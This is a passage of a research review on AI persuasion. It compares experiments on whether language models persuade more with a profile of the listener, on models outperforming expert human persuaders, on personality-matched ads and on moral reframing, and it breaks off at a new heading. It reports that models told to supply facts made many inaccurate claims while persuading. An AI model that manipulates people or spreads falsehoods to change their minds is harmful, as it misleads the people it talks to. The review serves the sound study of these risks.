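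The study isn't strong evidence against an effect of profiles either. With just over 80 people per group in the analysis, it could easily have missed an effect like the one in the original debates. Its main measure also counted any change of opinion, including movement away from the chatbot's position. By the end of the debate, GPT-4o's stated position had moved more than a point toward the participant's, and a persuader that keeps conceding may not be a good test of what a profile can do.

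Two other studies provide less evidence on this question. *Tailored Truths* (2025) tested personalization, made-up statistics and a combination of both in debates with the smaller model GPT-4o-mini, but had only 33 participants. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reused the debate propositions from Salvi and colleagues with 32 people and found that language models persuaded them more than a control conversation did. It also has a condition labeled "personal", but the label refers to participants choosing their own topics, not to a profile.

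The finding that a profile helps a model in debate still depends mainly on 300 conversations with a model from 2023. Much more evidence has appeared on whether models without a profile can be more persuasive than people.

### Newer models beat experts without a profile

In 2025, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found that models and humans were about equally persuasive on average. It pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants, and the models' average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). Results varied a lot between studies, and the average combines very different tasks. Seven of the 12 comparisons involved a single written message, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are older than GPT-4.

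When the researchers analyzed several features of the studies together, models appeared to do better in conversations than in single messages. The researchers warn against relying on this analysis, which estimated six numbers from only 12 results. It also implied that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models after accounting for other differences, which seems unlikely and suggests that the analysis was fitting noise.

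*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with much stronger human opponents. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, chatted by text with a person or a model for around 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about something nonpolitical. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

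The models beat all the human persuaders, who were experienced debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research, and the best performer won £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

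| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement | The models' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practice against the model, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and look up what the model would have said at any point. Their effect rose to 9.7 percentage points after coaching, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant, and the models still led by 4.1 points.

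The models lost their lead only when Hackenburg and colleagues held them to human message length and speed, at which point they did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took around a minute and a half, while the unrestricted models wrote 294 words almost instantly. The limits also reduced the models' checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across all the human and model groups, the number of these claims correlated closely with persuasiveness, whether or not the claims were accurate.

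This is good evidence that the models' advantage depends on how much they can say and how fast, but weaker evidence that the factual claims themselves cause it, because the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together.

The models were also better at changing behavior. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to a model gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. But in a follow-up five to ten months after the policy experiments, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the models nor the canvassers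 had a detectable effect.

Profiles don't appear to have affected these results. In the policy experiments, the researchers told every model to persuade by providing information, and they describe no profile for either the models or the humans. The models may still have informally tailored their arguments to what people revealed during the conversation. But human persuaders who said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or attentive listening did no better than those who relied on facts. Of the 14 personal characteristics the researchers examined, only prior opinion and knowledge of the issue significantly changed the size of the models' lead.

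A language model therefore doesn't need a profile to beat people, even experts. None of the models in this study had a profile, so its results don't show whether one would make these newer models more persuasive. The large studies that compare tailored messages with generic ones test this more directly, and mostly find small gains.

Message length might explain why those gains were small and the one in the debates was larger. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that making more claims may persuade partly because it raises the chance of including an argument that suits the listener. If so, a profile would be less useful to a model that can make 37 claims. GPT-4 wrote only a sentence or two per turn in the debates, so choosing the right argument would have mattered much more. An experiment could test this by varying both whether models get a profile and how much they can write.

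## Do tailored messages beat strong messages written for everyone?

When researchers give the same model a profile in one condition and withhold it in another, the profile usually adds little or nothing to the model's persuasiveness. The largest such experiment found a gain of less than half a percentage point. The results vary, though, and it isn't obvious why a profile seemed to help GPT-4 so much more in the debates.

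### Single messages on four issues

Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write arguments about digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO and renewable energy. About 64% of participants read one tailored message on one of these issues, 16% read a generic one and 10% a falsely targeted one. The remaining 10% read no message. All the prompts told GPT-4 to be as persuasive as possible, whether or not they included a profile.

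The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message added to agreement, compared with reading nothing.

| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Falsely targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| China sanctions | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| NATO support | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

Generic messages did significantly better than tailored ones on China and, more narrowly, on NATO. On privacy, tailored messages did better, but not significantly, and messages tailored to false profiles worked just as well as those tailored to true ones. No message had much effect on views about renewable energy, which most people already supported.

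On average, tailored messages were 1.37 points less persuasive than generic ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.226). That P value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −3.6 to +0.8 points. The experiment is good evidence against a large benefit from this kind of tailoring, but it can't rule out a gain of half a point.

The false targeting condition helps to show what went wrong. Write F for the effect of a falsely targeted message, with T and U for the tailored and untailored messages as before. Then

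T − U = (T − F) + (F − U) = 1.71 − 3.08 = −1.37

GPT-4's messages did 1.71 points better when it had the reader's correct attributes than when it had the wrong ones, but messages written for the wrong person did 3.08 points worse than messages written for everyone. On average, only the second difference is statistically significant, although correct attributes made a clear difference on NATO. An accurate profile may mostly have made up for the loss from writing for a narrower audience. Some of that loss could also come from mismatches that put readers off, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

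Giving GPT-4 a fuller profile didn't clearly help. It received one, three, five, seven or nine attributes, and each additional one raised the effect by only 0.13 points on average (P = 0.20). Tailored messages worked better on people aged 46 or over than on younger people, but their effect didn't differ significantly by gender, education, party, political engagement or religion. With that many comparisons, the age difference may well be due to chance.

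The tailoring was also hard to notice. People who got a message written for them were only about 4 percentage points more likely than people who got a generic one to say the message would persuade someone somewhat similar to themselves.

### The same argument in different words

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Lisa Argyle and colleagues compared two possible sources of persuasion, tailoring and conversation. They ran two experiments in May 2024, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's opinion, if they had one.

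Some participants read a generic message, and others read one tailored to about a dozen of their attributes, including income, religion and party. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued for a position. A fourth had a "motivational interview", in which the model asked questions that might lead people to persuade themselves. Persuasion did not increase in that order, although the researchers had expected it to. Most of the treatments moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the motivational interview was often the least effective.

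The experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, so tailoring may have a small benefit that they missed. They also can't fully separate the effect of tailoring from that of conversation, because GPT-4 had each participant's profile during the conversation. Even with both the profile and the conversation, GPT-4 wasn't clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

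Argyle and colleagues also examined how the messages differed. When they converted each message into numbers representing its meaning and plotted the results, tailored and generic messages formed separate clusters. But when GPT-4o summarized each message's main argument in one sentence, the summaries overlapped heavily. GPT-4 had apparently used the profile to change the presentation more than the main argument.

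The researchers wanted the arguments to be similar so that differences in quality wouldn't distort the comparison. As a result, the experiments provide little evidence about tailoring that gives different people different reasons. Salvi and colleagues suspected that the profile had helped this way in the debates.

### Three ways to tailor a conversation

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested tailoring in conversations on a much larger scale. In three experiments, British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 and explained their opinion in writing. They then talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers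 report 76,977 participants, but these were 42,357 individuals, some of whom took part more than once.

The simplest of their three methods added the person's rating and written explanation to the prompt, so the model could address the person's actual reasons for opposing a policy instead of inferring them from age or party.

The second method was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples. The researchers used about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. In about half of these, they also gave the model the person's opinion, explanation and nine other attributes, including age, party, trust in AI and how important the issue was to them. They wanted the model to learn how successful persuaders use such information.

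The third method used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. The researchers built it by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. For half of the participants, the reward model could also use their profile.

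Across all methods and experiments, giving the models a profile of the person increased the change in opinion by 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Without a profile, the models moved opinions by 8.5 points, so the relative gain was about 5%.

This average combines 11 estimates, ranging from −0.20 to +0.94 points. The highest came from openly available models with replies picked by a reward model, and fine-tuning alone gained 0.02 points. The 11 estimates vary about as much as they would by chance if the true gain were 0.43 points every time, so they don't show that reward models are the best way to tailor messages.

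The comparison may understate the value of knowing about someone, because a model without a profile could still respond to what the person wrote during the conversation. The 0.43 points are therefore the benefit of having the information from the start, compared with picking some of it up along the way.

Hackenburg and colleagues take the small gain from tailoring as support for theories in which a message affects different people in similar ways. That is plausible, but the gain also depends on how well a model uses the information it has about each person. If people differed greatly in what persuades them but the models couldn't match arguments to people, the gain would still be small.

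### More facts, less accuracy

Telling the models to supply facts and evidence made a bigger difference than giving them a profile. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions on how to persuade. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points. The instruction to supply facts and evidence moved them 2.29 points more (1.84 to 2.75), which is more than five times the gain from a profile. An instruction to appeal to the person's moral values did worse than the basic one.

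To find out why facts worked so well, Hackenburg and colleagues measured the information density of the conversations by having GPT-4o count the checkable claims. Its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Instructions that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per claim. At that rate, a profile adds about as much persuasion as one and a half extra claims.

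Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and for 75% among models that had only their developers' training or that training plus a reward model. This doesn't prove that the claims themselves changed people's minds, because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims. An instruction to supply facts may also change a conversation's tone or structure.

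The models were less accurate when they supplied more facts. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to supply information, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. The instruction to supply information also lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of the fact-checkers.

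The false claims were probably a by-product of supplying so many facts. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, to use made-up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

Facts also seem to have mattered most in experiments on real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, which Lin and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature* as *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Brief conversations with an AI moved potential voters in the three countries toward the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Akbulut and colleagues describe the experiments as further support for the idea that models persuade by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and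 fabricated facts*, reached the same conclusion about both research projects and contrasted this use of information with tailoring. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign, as Nature Asia (2025) points out.

### Appeals for money

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested whether tailoring affects what people do with money. In each of two experiments, about 650 Americans saw six short social media posts on one page, each asking for donations to a different cancer charity. Each participant could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

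People wrote three of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other three. Each set of three contained a generic post, one tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and one tailored to someone with different attributes.

In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, and falsely tailored posts did worst. In the second, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely tailored ones. The gain over generic posts was statistically significant but amounted to only about a quarter of a cent. Participants saw all the posts side by side, so the gain partly reflects competition between the posts, and a tailored post shown on its own might raise less extra money.

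The model's tailoring probably did not produce this gain, because the researchers used the same GPT-4.5 posts in both experiments and replaced only the human-written ones. In the first experiment, students and researchers trained in behavioral science wrote for every group. In the second, ordinary Americans wrote for people like themselves and competed for $10 prizes. Caffier and colleagues suggest that tailoring worked better in the second experiment because writers and readers were more alike, but that similarity could only have improved the human-written posts.

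The donation figures combine human and model posts, and the benefit of tailoring did not differ significantly between the two. Participants also rated how persuasive each post was on a seven-point scale. In the second experiment, they rated GPT-4.5's tailored posts about as persuasive as its generic ones (4.93 and 4.94), but gave posts tailored to a wrong profile a lower score of 4.55.

### Comparing the experiments

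The table compares each model when it has a profile to the same model when it doesn't, except that the donation results also include posts by people. It includes the original debates and the later debate experiment by Jiang and colleagues.

| Experiment | Design | Attributes | Outcome | Gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One 200-word message from GPT-4 | One to nine demographic or political attributes | Agreement, 0–100 | −1.37 pp, not significant |
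| Argyle and colleagues | One message from GPT-4 | About a dozen, mostly demographic | Change in opinion | No clear gain |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversation with one of 19 models | Opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine others | Agreement, 0–100 | +0.43 pp |
| Caffier and colleagues, first experiment | Short posts by GPT-4.5 and people | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Share of a ten-cent bonus | No significant gain |
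| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | Short posts by GPT-4.5 and people | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Share of a ten-cent bonus | +2.6 pp |
| Salvi and colleagues | Timed debate with GPT-4 | Six demographic and political attributes | Agreement, 1–5 | Odds about 49% higher |
| Jiang and colleagues | Debate of at least ten minutes with GPT-4o | Demographics, self-description, openness to change, opinion | Change in opinion, five-point scale | +0.06 points, no clear gain |

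In the original debates, about two-thirds of GPT-4's 0.36-point advantage over human debaters came from tailoring. That is 0.24 points on a scale where the largest possible change is four points, or roughly 6 percentage points when converted for comparison with the other studies. The uncertainty is large, with an interval from roughly 0.3 to 12 percentage points, but the central estimate is more than ten times the gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found in conversations.

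### Why did the debates find a larger gain?

Something about the debates must explain the disagreement, but it isn't that they used better information about people. Salvi and colleagues used six basic facts about each person, and Hackenburg and Margetts used nearly all of the same ones. The models in the large conversation study had people's own reasons for their opinions, which should be more useful. Personality traits or moral values might work better than any of these, but the debates didn't use them.

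GPT-4 wrote both the debate arguments and the messages that Hackenburg and Margetts tested, so its crude picture of social groups can't explain why the results differed. Stereotyping could still have made some tailored messages worse than generic ones. But if it were the main obstacle, access to people's own explanations should have helped a lot, and the gain in the large conversation study was still small. None of these experiments tested whether models that represent a group's opinions more accurately also persuade its members better, though Hackenburg and Margetts called for research on this.

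Hackenburg and colleagues found only a small gain from tailoring in dialogue, and Jiang and colleagues found no clear one, although dialogue lets a model adapt a profile to what someone says. Conversation seems to make models more persuasive in general, but this benefit doesn't depend on a profile. In the large study, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved opinions 41% and 52% further in conversation than with a 200-word message.

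The strength of the generic message might matter more, since the debates' tight length limit may have made GPT-4 a weak persuader without a profile. The newer models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested against expert debaters in 2026 also had no profiles, but they significantly outperformed people in 45 of 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups. A profile has less to add when a generic approach works that broadly.

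The evidence for this explanation is mixed, and it still needs a direct test. Tailoring did worst on China and NATO, the issues on which Hackenburg and Margetts found the strongest generic messages. But if they overestimated a generic message's effect by chance, that error alone would make the message look strong and tailoring look bad. In the large conversation study, weaker open models gained no more from profiles than stronger commercial ones, although they may also have been worse at using the profiles. The charity posts also count against the explanation, because people rated GPT-4.5's tailored posts no higher than its generic ones, even though the posts averaged only 36 words.

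Another possible cause is that the debate prompts mentioned persuading the opponent only when GPT-4 had a profile. Hackenburg and Margetts asked for persuasive writing in every condition, as did Caffier and colleagues, and neither team found a clear benefit from the model's own tailoring. These results fit the explanation but don't confirm it, since the experiments differed from the debates in many other ways.

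Chance probably accounts for at least part of the difference. If the true gain were 0.43 percentage points, an experiment as small as the debates would find a statistically significant benefit only about once in 30 attempts. Such an unlikely result is less surprising here because the experiment became famous for what it found. Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because only large estimates reach significance in them. A profile may have helped GPT-4 more in short debates than it helped other models in long conversations, but the true gain was probably well below 6 points.

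## Do messages matched to personality work better?

The experiments so far mostly tailored messages to demographic facts and political views, which Teeny and Matz consider less promising than personality. Researchers usually measure personality by the Big Five traits. People high in openness to experience are curious and like novelty. Conscientious people are organized and dependable, extraverts are sociable and enthusiastic, and agreeable people are warm and considerate. People high in neuroticism tend to feel anxious or upset. Each trait is a scale, so a person can be anywhere from very introverted to very extraverted.

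### Three campaigns on Facebook

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested whether matching advertisements to personality changes what people buy. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers used Likes instead. The myPersonality database contained both people's Likes and their questionnaire scores, so the researchers could find the ten Likes with the most extraverted fans and the ten with the most introverted fans. Someone who liked "Making People Laugh" was placed in the extraverted audience, and someone who liked "Stargate" in the introverted one.

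The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women for a week. The team designed some ads for extraverts and others for introverts, and showed both kinds to each audience. The campaign reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. The table shows purchases per 100,000 people reached.

| Audience | Ads for extraverts | Ads for introverts |
|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | 14.4 | 11.4 |
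| Introverted | 8.1 | 15.9 |

Overall, people who saw a matching ad were 54% more likely to buy something. That is about five extra purchases per 100,000 people. They were no more likely to click on the ad.

The second campaign advertised a crossword app to people high or low in openness. Those who saw a matching ad were 31% more likely to install it, but this gain came entirely from people low in openness. In that group, 0.96% of those who saw the matching ad installed the app, compared with 0.41% of those who saw the other ad. People high in openness installed it slightly less often after seeing the matching ad, though that difference was not significant.

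For the third campaign, the researchers found that an audience a games company already targeted was unusually introverted. They compared the company's usual ad, which began "Ready? FIRE!", with a gentler one about winding down after a hard day. The gentler ad raised the odds of installation by 15%. Because there was no extraverted audience, the researchers couldn't tell from this comparison whether the ad suited introverts or was simply better. They reported further evidence that the gentler ad's general appeal didn't fully explain the result.

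### How Facebook chose who saw each ad

Eckles and colleagues objected that the way Facebook delivers ads could have skewed the campaigns' results. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's software decides which members see each ad, favoring people it predicts will respond. If the software showed a lively ad mostly to younger women and a quiet one mostly to older women, a difference in sales might come from age rather than the fit between ad and personality.

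*Reply to Eckles et al* agreed that such algorithms could undermine field studies in general, but argued that they were unlikely to explain these results. The design of the first two campaigns offers some protection. If Facebook had shown one ad to keener buyers, that ad should have sold better in both audiences. To imitate a matching effect, the software would have to find better prospects for the extravert ads among extraverts and for the introvert ads among introverts. That is still possible, because software that looks for likely buyers may find them more successfully when an ad suits its audience, which would exaggerate any real benefit of matching.

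The crossword campaign is a particular concern because its whole effect came from the audience low in openness, where the matching ad reached 18,210 people and the other ad only 8,926. This imbalance doesn't prove that the two groups differed in other ways, but assigning people at random in equal shares would not have produced it.

Newer tools haven't solved the problem. Braun and Schwartz (2024) found that even platforms' own tools for comparing ads show each ad to a different mix of users, which the advertiser can't see. The combined effect of an ad and its delivery therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from matching, though it may be all that matters to a company that plans to advertise on Facebook anyway.

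Sharp and colleagues went further and argued that the campaigns were evidence against psychological targeting. The original team disagreed in a second response, *Reply to Sharp et al* (2018).

### Ads from a one-line prompt

Survey experiments avoid the delivery problem because the researchers decide who sees which message. In their 2024 experiments with ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3, Matz and colleagues used prompts such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". For introverts, the prompt ended with "reserved and quiet" instead. They wrote similar pairs for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, but left out neuroticism because they expected ads for emotionally stable people to appeal to everyone.

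The project consisted of seven studies with 1,788 participants in total. In three of them, people compared the two ads in each pair on an 11-point scale and then completed a personality questionnaire. The table shows how strongly each trait predicted a preference for the ad written for people high in that trait. A coefficient of 0.29 means that when people scored one standard deviation higher on the trait, their preference for that ad was 0.29 standard deviations stronger.

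| Trait | iPhone, 120 people | iPhone, 471 people | Sneakers, 192 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Agreeableness | −0.17 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Openness and extraversion predicted preferences in all three studies, and agreeableness in none. Matz and colleagues suggest that agreeable people may respond well to persuasion of any kind, which would hide a preference for matching ads. They also point out that none of the ads mentioned altruism or harmony with others, so agreeable people may not have had much to respond to. They suggest that the model may have seen more examples of how open and extraverted people talk, because these traits are easier to observe.

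The pattern didn't change significantly when participants learned that an AI had written the ads, or even that it had tailored them to personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports a similar result for political ads.

The team originally wanted to tailor ads to several traits at once, but ChatGPT wrote one sentence for each trait instead of combining them. An ad for a curious introvert would have a sentence about curiosity followed by one about quiet. Newer models may do better, but these experiments tested only one trait at a time.

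### Political ads and openness

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, studied politics instead of shopping. They selected ten real ads from 1,552 that had appeared on Facebook in Britain. A language model that predicts readers' personalities from the text they consume gave each ad an openness score. Participants then rated how persuasive the ads were from 1 to 5 and answered questions about their own openness. The researchers calculated how poorly each ad matched each reader:

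Matching score = |reader's openness − ad's openness|

Both values are in standard deviations from the average, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. A perfect match scores 0. If a reader is one standard deviation above average and an ad is half a standard deviation below, the score is 1.5.

Ratings fell by 0.07 points for each additional point of mismatch in a study of 440 people, and by 0.08 in a second study of 804. Both effects were statistically significant but small. Even a mismatch of 1.5 points would lower a rating by only about a tenth of a point.

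The researchers then asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT to rewrite ads for people high or low in openness. They picked the ten pairs from each model that differed most in openness score, and tested each set on about 800 people. The effect of mismatch was 0.03 points for ChatGPT and 0.01 for GPT-3, and the GPT-3 result narrowly missed statistical significance. GPT-3 may have been bad at the task, since its two versions of an ad differed very little in openness on average.

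The effects may also be smaller because the rewritten ads kept the political message the same. The real ads came from different campaigns, and people high in openness tend to be more liberal, so they may have rated some ads higher because they agreed with the cause, regardless of style. This would make matching look more effective in the first two studies than it was. The generated versions are therefore a better test of how well rewriting an ad for someone's personality works.

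### When the topic matters more than the reader

Changing an ad's style can also change what it says about the product. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, had GPT-4 write messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination for people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. The smartwatch ad for people low in openness described health data, calls and payments. The one for people high in openness called the watch "a timepiece of art" and said much less about what it does. The 189 Chinese participants preferred messages matched to their personality in only one of the four combinations of topic and trait (vaccination with conscientiousness).

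In a second study with 219 people, the researchers told GPT-4 which features every message had to cover, so that the messages would differ mainly in style. Matching now had a significant effect for vaccination messages matched to either openness or conscientiousness, but for smartwatch messages only when they were matched to openness. The effects were more consistent than in the first study but not always larger. For vaccination and conscientiousness, the gap between high and low scorers shrank from about 0.7 standard deviations to less than 0.5. The two studies used different participants, and the new prompt also asked for less flashy language, so fixing the features may not explain the whole change.

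The third study, with 210 people, covered five more topics. All 18 comparisons favored matching, and all but two were statistically significant. Three comparisons concerned disaster relief donations and agreeableness, so at least one of those must have been significant. The lack of an effect for agreeableness in the earlier iPhone and sneaker studies may therefore have more to do with those products than with the trait.

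Xu and colleagues also found that some styles suited a topic regardless of who was reading. For a music festival, participants preferred the message written for extraverts by about 0.7 standard deviations on average. The preferences of high and low scorers differed by at most 0.68 on any topic, so introverts would still prefer the extravert version by at least 0.3 standard deviations. The festival's organizers should therefore send everyone the extravert version, although introverts like it less than extraverts do.

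*LLM-Generated Ads* by Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) compares ads written by models and people, with and without tailoring. In the first study, each of 400 Americans rated one ad for a fictional phone, written by either GPT-3.5 or a person and aimed at people high in openness or neuroticism. People high in openness gave GPT-3.5's openness ad an average product rating of 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 from other participants. The neuroticism ads showed no such benefit, and participants high in neuroticism tended to rate them slightly lower than others did.

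Those comparisons are between different people looking at the same ad, so the openness result may only mean that curious people like new phones. The study had no untailored ad that could settle this. When participants chose their favorite of the four ads, the two written by GPT-3.5 received 51.1% of the choices, about the same as the two written by people.

In the second study, 800 people chose between complete ads, with images, that appealed to general principles such as expert authority and popularity. Newer models, including GPT-5, wrote the text of the AI-generated ads. People preferred these ads 59.1% of the time, even though the models had no information about the reader. This fits the evidence from debates that models can be more persuasive than humans without a profile. The result doesn't show that tailoring made GPT-3.5 less persuasive, because the second study also used newer models,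 different human ads and AI-generated images.

### Preferring an ad and acting on it

People can prefer one ad to another even if neither changed their mind. Suppose an extravert would pay $400 for a phone before seeing any ads, and would still pay $400 after seeing a lively ad and a quiet one. She can honestly rate the lively ad as more effective.

Simchon and colleagues defend their use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which perceived persuasiveness had a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, which accounts for only about 17% of the variation. They also estimate that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 people out of every 100,000. They count someone as persuaded if that person's rating of the ad crosses the midpoint of the scale. Someone could call an ad persuasive without adopting its view, so the estimate doesn't measure votes.

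Matz and colleagues came closer to measuring behavior by asking people how much they would pay. In one study, 192 people rated four iPhone ads one at a time. For each additional standard deviation of extraversion, participants said they would pay $33 more for the phone in the extravert ad, after adjusting for their answers to the other ads. The corresponding increase for openness, $19, was not statistically significant.

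In a later study, 320 people each saw only one of two iPhone ads, so they couldn't compare them. People whose ad matched their personality still rated it as more effective (a coefficient of 0.25). Matching had no clear effect on what they would pay (0.04, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.27), though the interval is too wide to rule out a moderate benefit. Extraverts were willing to pay more for an iPhone whichever ad they saw.

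Only the last of the seven studies compared tailored ads with generic ones. The researchers invited back people whose personality scores they already had, and 297 took part. For each person, they picked whichever of openness, conscientiousness and extraversion was furthest from average. ChatGPT then wrote ads tailored to that trait for a weekend in Rome and a pair of sneakers. A disorganized person, for example, got an ad about sleeping in and ignoring schedules.

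People who saw the tailored Rome ad first said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw the generic one first. When the researchers compared each person's answers to both ads, the difference was $58. For sneakers, the differences were about $5 and $2, and neither was statistically significant. Matz and colleagues suggest that an ad can tailor more aspects of a trip than of a pair of shoes.

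The tailored Rome ads may have differed from the generic ad in detail as well as in personality match. The published examples of tailored ads contain roughly 90 to 120 words, while the generic example has about 70. Because the study had no false targeting condition, it can't show whether any effect came from the match or the extra detail. Participants also didn't have to pay for anything, and people often spend less than they say they will.

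Matching has therefore changed which ads people say they prefer, mostly for openness and extraversion, and sometimes how much they say they would pay. The evidence that matching changes purchases comes from Facebook campaigns without reliable random assignment. None of these experiments asked people for their opinion on a political issue before and after they read a matched message, and none used a model newer than GPT-4 to write the matched text. The success of personality-matched ads isn't evidence that personality would have worked better than demographics in the large political experiments, though it might have.

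## Does appealing to a listener's own moral values change minds?

Moral values are the other kind of attribute that Teeny and Matz recommend over demographics. They are more closely tied to politics than personality is, and researchers were testing moral appeals on political opinions years before language models could write such appeals.

### The five foundations

Much of this research relies on moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed. It sorts moral concerns into five foundations. Care is concern about others' suffering, and fairness is concern about justice, equality and cheating. Loyalty means standing by one's group, authority means respecting leaders and traditions, and purity means keeping the body and sacred things free from contamination.

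Researchers call care and fairness the individualizing foundations because they protect individuals. They call the other three the binding foundations because those hold groups together. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) scored Americans on each foundation from 0 to 5. Liberals averaged 3.7 on the individualizing foundations and 1.8 on the binding ones. Conservatives valued both sets about equally, averaging 3.2 and 2.9.

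The theory has critics. *The Argument and Some Objections*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, raises the question of why arguments based on these differences seem to work if the evidence for cultural differences in moral psychology is weak. Jansson and Strimling cite research suggesting that people's politics shape their moral judgments rather than the reverse. A persuader could still use the scores if they predict which arguments a person will accept.

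### One policy, two arguments

Moral reframing can use these foundations to fit an argument to its audience. Suppose a campaigner wants a town to support faster cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. She could argue from fairness that the people who burned the most fuel enjoyed the benefits, while farm laborers and small children will suffer the harm. She could add that polluters should pay for the damage they cause rather than leave it to their neighbors.

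She could argue from loyalty that the nation's own farms and coasts are at risk, and that earlier generations made sacrifices to pass them on. She might add that a country that makes its own power doesn't have to buy fuel from hostile governments.

Both arguments can be accurate, but they may lead people to support different policies later. Someone convinced by the first might also support aid to poor countries, while someone convinced by the second might prefer to spend the money on sea walls at home.

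### Why people argue from their own values

The social scientists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, who developed moral reframing, found that people rarely appeal to a listener's own moral values unprompted. They asked 93 liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would convince conservatives, and offered those who succeeded a chance at a $50 bonus. Only 9% appealed to a binding foundation (loyalty, authority or purity), while 74% appealed to care or fairness. About a third wrote something that contradicted conservative values, such as that readers' religion should play no part in the law. Among conservatives who wrote to liberals about making English the official language, 8% appealed to liberal values.

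Willer told Stanford News in 2015 that "moral reframing is not intuitive to people." People recognize a reframed argument more easily than they write one. When Feinberg and Willer showed people a conventional argument and a reframed one, 64% of liberals and 85% of conservatives picked the reframed one as more likely to persuade the other side. Some of these people, including a fifth of the liberals, said they still wouldn't use the reframed argument.

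Politicians show a similar pattern. Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer (2023), in *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates*, analyzed 144 American presidential debates since 2000 and found that progressive candidates appealed to binding values least.

### Experiments with human-written arguments

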